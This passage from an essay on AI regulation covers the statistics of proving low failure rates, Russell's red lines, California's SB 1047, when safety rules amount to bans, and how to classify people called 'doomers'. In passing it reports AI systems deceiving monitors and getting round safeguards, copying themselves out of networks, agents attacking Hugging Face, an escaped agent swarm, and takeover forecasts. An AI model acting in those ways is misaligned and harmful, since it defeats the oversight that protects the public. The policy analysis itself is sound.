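Let *p* be the chance that a model fails in a single trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any *p* that would make a record of no failures less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. So after 300 trials with no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 100 million, they need about 300 million trials with no failures. If the model fails once, they need about 470 million trials in total.

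A company whose chatbot answers billions of questions could run 300 million short tests. But a test of whether a model will sabotage a project or break out of a network may take an hour. Running 300 million of those would take about 34,000 years one at a time, or nearly three and a half years with 10,000 copies of the model running at once. If the company then changed the model, it would have to justify relying on the old results.

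Even a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per use would mean about ten failures a day if people used the model a billion times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe has to be added up over all the times anyone will ever use the model.

Suppose a regulator wants that total risk to be below 1 in 1,000, and customers will use the model *N* times. The chance of catastrophe per use must then be below 1 in 1,000*N*. Showing this takes 3,000*N* trials without a catastrophe, so the developer would have to run 3,000 tests for every time a customer will use the model. For a total risk below 1 in 100 million, the developer would have to run 300 million tests per use. More computing power doesn't remove the problem, because it also lets customers use the model more.

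Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Aircraft makers face a similar problem. Regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through test flights alone would take 3 billion hours, or more than 300,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine tests with reasoning about the design. If a plane has three independent control systems, each of which fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is less than one in a billion. Engineers can test each system for 3,000 hours, and they know enough about hydraulics and wiring to defend the assumption that one failure will not cause the others.

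AI companies also combine several safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what it does and restrict its access to other computers. But if the same cause can make all three fail, together they may be little better than one. For example, a model that can deceive its monitor may also be able to get around the other safeguards, so companies can't calculate the chance that all three fail by multiplying their failure rates.

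A law can require extensive testing without becoming a ban, so long as a model passes when competent testers have looked for dangers using agreed methods and found none. An approval regime that required test results to show that the risk of catastrophe is tiny would be a de facto ban. Developers could meet that standard only if officials also accepted another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

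### Stuart Russell's red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants governments to make developers prove that their AI systems will not cross certain "red lines". Under his proposal, an AI system could not, for example, copy itself without permission, break into other computers, help terrorists make biological weapons or defame real people. Most of these are specific acts that an outsider could recognize, unlike "being unsafe", and hardly anyone would argue that AI systems should be allowed to do them.

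The usual objection is that no developer can comply. Nobody fully understands how language models produce text, so nobody can prove what they will never write. Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that developers might argue that preventing such behavior was too hard, but he did not accept this as an excuse. He expected researchers to develop provably safe forms of AI eventually, and thought governments could then make them compulsory. He often compares AI with aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, where companies have to demonstrate safety before they can operate. Regulators would not exempt a reactor from safety analysis because the company said it was too complicated to analyze.

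This is a good answer to the charge that the rule would be unfair. Developers chose to build systems they don't understand, and the public has more reason to worry if those systems are hard to control. But the rule could still amount to a ban. If Russell is right that companies cannot yet provide the proof, a law that required it today would keep every covered model off the market until they could. Someone who thinks current models are too dangerous to sell could openly defend that result.

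How long the ban would last depends on the red line. A developer may be able to prove something about the computers around a model even if it can prove little about the model itself. In 2009 researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 10,000 lines of code, did what its specification required. A company could try to build a similarly small program that controls all traffic leaving its servers, and prove that it never lets a copy of the model through. The proof would rule out a copy leaving over the network, but not an employee carrying one out on a disk.

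Proof is harder for biological weapons than for self-copying because the danger is in the answers, which the company wants customers to see. A proof would need a precise definition of which sentences help a terrorist, but a paragraph about growing a virus that helps a terrorist might also help a student pass an exam. Better tools for proving theorems would not supply that definition. Defamation is harder still, since whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts about the person that the model may not have. A law that required strict proof for every red line would therefore ban general-purpose chatbots for much longer than a law that required it only for self-copying.

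Whether the requirement amounts to a ban also depends on what counts as proof. If regulators accepted strong evidence, such as extensive testing together with limits on what a model can access, some developers could probably comply with some of the red lines now. The rule would then work as a permit requirement, but it would give up much of the certainty that makes Russell's proposal attractive.

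### California's SB 1047

The best-known American fight over whether a requirement amounted to a ban was about California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which would have demanded much less than proof. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

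Under the final version, before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. If there was an unreasonable risk of this, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill therefore restricted internal use more clearly than most of the laws and bills that followed it.

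SB 1047 did forbid training and release until a developer had met certain conditions. But developers did not need an agency's approval, and the leading companies could meet the conditions. At an international summit in Seoul that May, several of them had promised to write similar safety plans. The bill required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied to carmakers, doctors and landlords. It did not require a developer to show that the risk was zero or to quantify it. For a company that sold access to a model running on its own servers, the bill was a safety requirement backed by penalties.

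The bill's critics had a better case about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Critics including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta, which published open models itself, warned that the bill would cripple open-source AI. One worry was the shutdown requirement, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

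The other worry was harder to fix. A developer remained responsible for versions of its model that other people had modified cheaply, and anyone who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. A company could still have published a model that lacked dangerous abilities. But if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and only its trained refusals prevented this, publishing it would have been very hard to reconcile with reasonable care. For such models, SB 1047 might in effect have banned open release. Its supporters could reply that the bill was meant to stop the publication of dangerous models whose safeguards could be removed. But Meta had reason to worry that its future models would fall into this category.

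Earlier drafts were stricter. The version Wiener introduced would have barred a developer from starting to train some models while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, a risk that is hard to judge before the model exists. It also exposed developers to perjury charges for false statements to a new state agency. Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury provision in August, but some opponents kept describing the bill as if little had changed. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, concluded that the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

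When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not veto it for being a ban. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which doesn't forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

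### Hard cases

The table applies the three questions to seven rules. The first five are simplified examples. The sixth is Russell's proposal, read as a demand for strict proof before release, and the seventh is the final text of SB 1047.

| Rule | Does it forbid the activity at first? | Can a developer meet the condition? | What it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mandatory test with no pass mark | Yes, until the developer runs the test | Yes | Release | Testing requirement |
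| Approval with a three-year queue | Yes | Yes, after waiting | Release | Approval regime that works as a three-year ban on each model |
| A duty to explain the whole model | Yes | No | Release | De facto ban on release |
| A six-month pause | Yes | No, but it ends by itself | Training | Temporary ban on development |
| A ban until scientists agree it is safe to proceed | Yes | Not without the scientists | Development | Open-ended ban on development |
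| Russell's red lines | Yes | Not for most of the lines at present | Release | De facto ban on release until proof is available |
| SB 1047 | Yes, until safeguards are in place | Yes, except perhaps for dangerous open models | Training and release | Safety requirement |

If a mandatory test has no pass mark, a bad result can embarrass the company but doesn't stop it from releasing the model. The test would amount to a ban, however, if only a government laboratory could run it and the laboratory had no free appointments.

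That is how the three-year queue works. If developers produce a new generation of models each year, a model that was at the frontier when the company applied will be three generations old, and probably no longer at the frontier, by the time customers can buy it. The rule would in effect ban the release of frontier models, even though on paper it is an ordinary approval regime in which every applicant might eventually succeed. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a model may go on sale unless officials object, which would turn the approval regime into a power to block.

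The duty to explain the whole model is a ban because researchers can't yet do it. If they learn how, it will become a demanding but ordinary requirement. A company might one day be able to explain a finished model before releasing it, but a duty to explain the model before training would always be a ban, because there would be nothing to explain yet.

The six-month pause is more clearly a ban than the queue is, but it would burden companies much less, so the test does not measure how burdensome a rule is. A developer might reasonably prefer a short ban with a fixed end to an approval process with no deadline. Someone who objects to bans on principle would have to explain why a rule's form matters more than the delay it causes.

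The most disputed case is a ban that ends when scientists agree that development would be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "prohibition" with this condition and a second one, public support. Russell signed it, but he said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It does resemble a safety requirement, because developers could help to meet the scientific condition by publishing good evidence, which would not be possible under a permanent prohibition. But a builder can get a permit by satisfying an inspector who applies known rules, while an AI company would have to wait for a whole profession to agree by no stated procedure, and then for the public. Until someone can say which experiment would be enough, the proposal is a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, and calling it a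 safety requirement hides how little control a developer would have over when it ended.

### Disputes over the test

People disagree about what developers will be able to do in the foreseeable future, so the line may seem too vague to be useful. If Dario Amodei gets the "MRI for AI" he hopes for, and such a scan would satisfy the law, a duty to explain models might be a pause of several years. A pessimist about interpretability would expect the pause to be permanent. This disagreement is about research progress, so people can argue about it with evidence. They can also avoid much of it by attaching a date to their claims. For example, a company could refute "No developer can meet this standard today" by meeting the standard.

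Legislators can also make the line clearer by specifying the tests, the passing result and the deadline for a decision, so that developers can work out whether they would pass. A bill that requires "safety" and leaves the rest to an agency lets officials impose a ban, and nobody can tell whether it amounts to one until the agency has written its rules.

A requirement passes this test if even one developer can meet it, so a start-up might complain that a rule only Google can afford to comply with is still a ban. It is a ban for the start-up, but the public would still get the technology, so the complaint is about competition. Legislators can often address that complaint by subsidizing tests or exempting small firms, neither of which would help if nobody could pass.

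Another objection is that the lawmakers' intentions should count. A politician might support a testing law in the hope that every model fails, and critics would feel misled if told that the law was not a ban. Their suspicion has a precedent in American drug policy. The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 taxed transfers of cannabis instead of outlawing the drug. The rate was $1 an ounce for people who had registered with the government and $100 an ounce for those who had not. The higher rate was far more than the drug was worth, so in practice people who had not registered could not legally buy it. The Supreme Court upheld that rate in 1950, reasoning that a tax can be valid even if it deters the activity it taxes.

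The tax worked as a prohibition for those buyers because of its size, and would have done so even if every member of Congress had sincerely wanted the revenue. A $2 tax passed by people who hated cannabis would have left the drug on sale. Motives still help predict how officials will apply a vague text. An agency head who has called for a halt to AI will probably read "adequately safe" more strictly than one who has invested in it. But once the standard is clear, whether it amounts to a ban depends on whether developers can meet it, not on what its sponsors hoped.

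A safety requirement amounts to a ban if nothing in the regulated class can meet it. A brake standard is not a ban on cars, because carmakers can fit better brakes and go on selling cars. Accelerationists sometimes argue that the distinction is empty because every safety rule stops something. A brake standard does ban cars with bad brakes, and a safety standard for AI does ban some AI, but that doesn't make either one a ban on the whole class.

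Whether a requirement amounts to a ban can depend on how someone describes the class of models it covers. A law against releasing unproven models is a total ban if the class is "unproven models", but it may be a mild requirement if the class is "large models". To avoid this, the description should leave out the condition that the law imposes. SB 1047 covered models above a certain size and cost, and some of them could have met its conditions. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would ban all training runs above its limit while the halt lasted, whatever precautions developers took.

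## How to class people with mixed positions

People are harder to class than laws, because a person can combine almost any view of the danger of AI with almost any view of what governments should do about it. People who call someone an AI doomer usually apply one of three rules, mostly without saying which. Under the belief rule, a doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Under the ban rule, it is someone who wants AI development stopped. Under the regulation rule, it is anyone who wants the law to restrict AI companies, for instance by requiring tests before release.

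### The case for each rule

Under the belief rule, a doomer is literally someone who expects doom. Growiec and Prettner use the word this way, for people who expect a superintelligent AI to take over and probably leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless. The rule requires a probability threshold, which is hard to set. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50 percent, which would exclude Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10 to 20 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would include him, but it would also include Elon Musk, who runs a company that builds frontier models and, according to Axios, has put his P(doom) at around 20 percent.

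Supporters of the ban rule can reply that legislators vote on bills, not on probabilities. A signature on a public statement is also firmer evidence than a number given in an interview. Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays Hinton's answer from an interview with The Guardian. He said he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. If Hinton doesn't treat the figure as a prediction, it is odd to classify him by it.

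People support bans for unrelated reasons, so defining a doomer as someone who supports a development ban groups people who fear extinction with people who fear unemployment. The definition leaves out anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely but doesn't support a ban because they expect it to fail. Anyone using it also has to decide whether a six-month pause counts as a ban.

Accelerationists have a serious argument for the regulation rule, though it looks like the crudest of the three. A testing law needs an agency with staff, a list of covered companies and the power to stop releases. Once these exist, a later government can halt AI by raising the pass mark. Nuclear power is the obvious precedent. Congress never banned reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and no American reactor whose builders first applied after that began commercial operation until 2023. High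 costs, slower growth in demand for electricity and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged builders, so people dispute how much of the delay licensing caused.

Accelerationists can support their case by citing even people who favor testing. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recommends rules modeled on aviation. But he adds that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and that this might call for more aggressive measures. He says policymakers should lay the foundations for a faster response now. Someone who would oppose a halt under any circumstances therefore has a reason to oppose laying those foundations.

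The argument that a testing law might lead to a halt in AI development doesn't show that the law's supporters want one. The Federal Aviation Administration has certified aircraft for decades without ending aviation. A voter who wants AI tested on that model but would oppose a halt is not responsible for what a future official might do with the testing agency.

The other accelerationist argument is that testing serves incumbents. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, is one of its loudest proponents, according to AFP's guide on eNCA. The worry is fair for some bills, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of a halt. A company that wants to shut out competitors needs a rule it can meet itself, and a halt would stop it along with everyone else. An executive who supports licensing only to protect market share may not fear AI at all, in which case "doomer" is the wrong word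 for him.

The regulation rule also covers far too many people, including most of the 86 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they wanted independent safety standards. Yet both it and the ban rule leave out fatalists, who think nothing will help and so have no reason to support any law. Fatalists were the people "doomer" described most accurately when the word was used about peak oil.

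### Dario Amodei

Amodei rates the danger of AI high but continues to build it. In September 2025, an interviewer asked for his P(doom), a term he said he hated, and he estimated a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase covers more than extinction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that the risk is one fixed number, and objects to people who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. Although his estimate of the danger therefore depends on policy, he can still state the two separately.

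His policy became stricter during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

By September, Amodei also wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought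 an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay ran from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that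 after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore opposes a general ban, but the legislation he outlined includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Depending on its wording, that limit could forbid one method of development outright, which would make it a narrow development ban.

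People more worried than Amodei think this is too little. Amodei claims that Anthropic's example starts a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". He may be right, but whether Amodei's policy is good enough doesn't change what kind of policy it is.

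Amodei has complained that his warnings get him accused of "doomerism", but he has also used the word against others. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he urged readers to avoid doomerism, by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

### Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a doomer under all three rules. He expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and he wants a worldwide halt. But he is not a fatalist, because he thinks a halt would prevent the disaster if it held.

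Hinton supports a prohibition at a much lower probability. In the Guardian interview he put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next few decades at 10 to 20 percent. A month earlier he had told the BBC that nobody knew how to make a sound estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1 percent. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be 10 years away or less. In Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), Hinton says extinction could happen without any malicious user, because an AI that cares mainly about achieving the goals people give it may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people.

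He signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2026 he told The Times of London that developing superintelligence was extremely unwise before scientists agreed that people could control it and use it safely, according to Vesti.ru's Russian summary, *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*. He has compared AI to a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. The comparison fits a conditional prohibition, because a sensible passenger would stay out of the car only until it was fixed.

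Hinton now supports a prohibition, but in 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent that year, and his estimate has risen only modestly since, so you can't reliably infer his policy from his estimate.

Yoshua Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he saw roughly a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. He signed both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. In October 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so he would presumably still support a prohibition if his estimate fell sharply. But he also supports building some kinds of AI, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop systems that answer questions and make predictions without pursuing goals of their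 own.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, and he now sits on the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although loss of control is a different outcome from extinction.

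Christiano distinguished an AI takeover from mass death in November, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. In a takeover, by his definition, AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it, but he would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived.

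He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast the following week, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that he thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

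Wells wrote in a subheading that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano was more careful on the opening night, saying that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below half. If a woman has a 30 percent chance of dying because of AI, 25 percent from heart disease and 20 percent from cancer, AI is her most likely cause of death, but she will probably die of something else.

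On the podcast, he proposed a narrower policy than his forecast might suggest. He said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought the security improvements would take months, possibly 6 to 12, and admitted few people shared his view.

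This is a pause on one kind of research, and the companies could end it by fixing their security. Christiano also hopes governments will slow AI development, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

### Strict approval without extinction

Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and has generally rated literal extinction as unlikely. In March 2023 he wrote that he was worried about mediocre AI, which companies deploy widely even though it is unreliable. Two months later he told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide deployment, much as drugs do. He had also signed the pause letter, so he might count as a doomer under the ban rule because of that one signature, though not under the belief rule.

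The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, is further from the popular picture of a doomer. In August 2023 it and two other groups published *Zero Trust AI Governance*. *Zero Trust AI Governance* argued that companies should have to prove their systems are not harmful, and that the law should ban some uses, such as emotion recognition. The institute's leaders have argued that policymakers who concentrate on an apocalypse lose sight of harms already happening.

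Putting the burden of proof on companies can be stricter than the tests Amodei wants, which his company could pass. If officials demanded firm proof, the rule would in effect ban the release of frontier models. People who think extinction is a distraction would then be supporting a stricter rule than Amodei, whom AFP calls a doomer.

### Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon

When discussing the superintelligence bill, Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Roll Call reports that he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. These remarks do not support reading him as a labor politician who has borrowed the extinction argument. His data center bill does support that reading, since most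 of its conditions concern jobs, electricity bills and the environment.

Those would be terrible events, but people would survive them. Sanders has cited Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe us out, though he has not committed himself to a probability in these statements. The fairest summary is that he fears loss of control and mass casualties as well as unemployment, and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

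Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Its introduction lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as reasons for concern, along with extinction, so his signature doesn't establish what he thinks about extinction. His other arguments have been largely about work and corporate power. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI would eviscerate the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on. He also complained on his podcast that a nail salon in Washington faced more restrictions than the most dangerous technologies in history. That complaint suggests he is worried about more than jobs, but it doesn't indicate how likely he thinks extinction is.

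The table lists each person's beliefs and policy positions separately, then applies the three rules. "Loosely" means the belief rule covers the person only if the rule has a low threshold or counts catastrophes other than extinction.

| Person or group | Stated belief | Stated policy | Belief rule | Ban rule | Regulation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extinction nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (2025) | Worldwide halt (2023, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
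| Hinton | 10–20% chance of extinction in coming decades (2026) | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe (2025, 2026) | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | About 20% chance of catastrophe (2023) | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence (2025) | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | About 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year (2026) | Pause on improving algorithms until security is fixed (2026) | Loosely | Partly | Yes |
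| Amodei | 25% chance of things going very badly (2025) | Mandatory testing and a slower pace, no general halt (2026) | Loosely | No | Yes |
| Marcus | Extinction unlikely (2023) | Safety review before wide release, and a six-month pause (2023) | No | Partly | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Apocalyptic risk a distraction (2023) | Companies must prove systems harmless, some uses forbidden (2023) | No | No | Yes |
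| Sanders | Fears catastrophe, gives no figure of his own (2026) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI (2026) | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Bannon | Fears job losses and a dangerous technology (2025) | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence (2025) | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

### Ben, who says 5 percent

Ana's colleague Ben puts P(doom) at 5 percent. He wants mandatory testing and explainability but opposes a ban. He has to say what he means by each of these terms before anyone can class him.

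Suppose he uses "doom" to mean literal extinction by 2100 if governments add no new rules. A 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, more than the population of the United States. He can reasonably demand expensive precautions, and he can also reasonably oppose a ban if he thinks testing would remove almost as much of the risk at a lower cost.

Ben uses "testing" to mean that outside experts should check whether each frontier model can help with weapons, can hack or tries to escape control, and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. Developers can comply with this requirement now.

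Someone who says he opposes a ban but supports an "explainability" requirement might contradict himself, depending on what he means by the word. If he wants disclosure and reasons for decisions, companies can mostly comply. If he wants nobody to release a model until someone understands all of its workings, he supports a de facto ban on release. He might not notice the contradiction, because he is thinking of a ban on building models when he says he opposes a ban.

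A good way to find out is to ask what he would want if every company failed to meet the requirement. If he says the models should stay off the market for as long as it takes, he supports a conditional ban on release and should say so. If he says regulators should accept the best evidence available, such as thorough tests and a working alarm for deception, he wants a safety requirement, as he claimed.

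Given that answer, Ben is a doomer under the belief rule only if its threshold is 5 percent or lower, as it was for some of the people Ruby met at a party. He is a doomer under the regulation rule but not under the ban rule. Someone told only that Ben is a doomer would probably guess that he expects extinction and wants AI stopped, and both guesses would be wrong. It is more accurate to say that he thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance, wants mandatory testing and disclosure, and opposes a ban on development.

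An accelerationist might still suspect that Ben's testing law is really a way to halt development. Ben can answer that suspicion by agreeing to write the pass mark and a deadline for decisions into the statute. If he refused every such limit on the agency's discretion, the accelerationist would have better reason to doubt him.

Ben could change his view of a ban without changing his estimate, or the reverse. If China and the United States signed a treaty that inspectors could enforce, he might support a ban while keeping his estimate at 5 percent. If another swarm of agents escaped, he might raise his estimate to 20 percent and still think a ban would collapse within a year.

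### More than two dimensions

People disagree about more than belief and policy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue for a fuller picture in *Views on AI aren't binary*, a revision of their 2023 paper. They begin with the strong criticism the pause letter drew from researchers who also wanted to reduce AI's harms. The press treated this as a fight between the "Ethics" and "Alignment" camps.

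Bristow and his co-authors list questions on which people disagree within each camp as well as between camps. These include whether AI will soon do most of the economically useful work people do, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether models that anyone can download will pose a serious risk. Many people combine answers in ways that fit neither stereotype. They also list groups that belong to neither camp, such as security professionals, open-source developers and people in the countries where most of humanity lives.

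Two of their findings support classing beliefs separately from policy positions. They think a root disagreement between the camps is over the likelihood of an AI that nobody can control. They also find that the camps support many of the same policy proposals. AI Now and Amodei, for example, disagree about catastrophe, but both want companies to satisfy an outside party before releasing a model.

Bristow and colleagues also argue, drawing on research into political conflict, that sorting people into rigid camps does harm because it leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side on some point and so make that point easier to take seriously. Christiano is an example, because a call to pause research is more persuasive from a member of OpenAI's board than from a longtime opponent of the industry. Once people class him as a "doomer", they expect such a call and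 can discount it, as many did with Jacob Coxon's.

The paper is a limited guide to the word "doomer" because it is about Ethics and Alignment, not doomers and boosters, and doesn't offer its own classification. A group's name can also be useful even when its members disagree. Conservatives disagree about trade, religion and war, but "conservative" still helps a listener guess how someone will vote. "Doomer" is much less helpful. Everyone in the table wants some regulation, and someone who knew only that a speaker had called all nine doomers could not tell which of them want superintelligence banned.

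### Fitting it in a headline

Editors object on practical grounds that the accurate description of Ben takes a whole sentence, while "AI doomer" takes two words. The sentence is too long for a headline, and readers will not remember it.

Headline writers often do without the label, though, because they need to report only the newsworthy part of a person's position. The headline on Constantin's article gave Christiano's role, his probability and the period that probability covered in 12 words. The headline on Lotz's article, also in 12 words, reported what Amodei had done and what he was asking for. The Information's headline used the label "Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon" but gave neither an estimate nor a policy.

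A partial description can also mislead. Someone who reads only that an OpenAI board member sees a 10 percent risk of AI takeover may assume he wants to ban AI, so the article has to state his policy position early.

The objection is stronger for guides like AFP's, which need one heading for several people. "Want superintelligence banned" is short enough and would cover Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Sanders and Bannon. It would not cover all five of AFP's doomers, because one of them, Amodei, opposes a general halt. All five have warned the public about AI, so an editor could put "Sounding the alarm" above their names.
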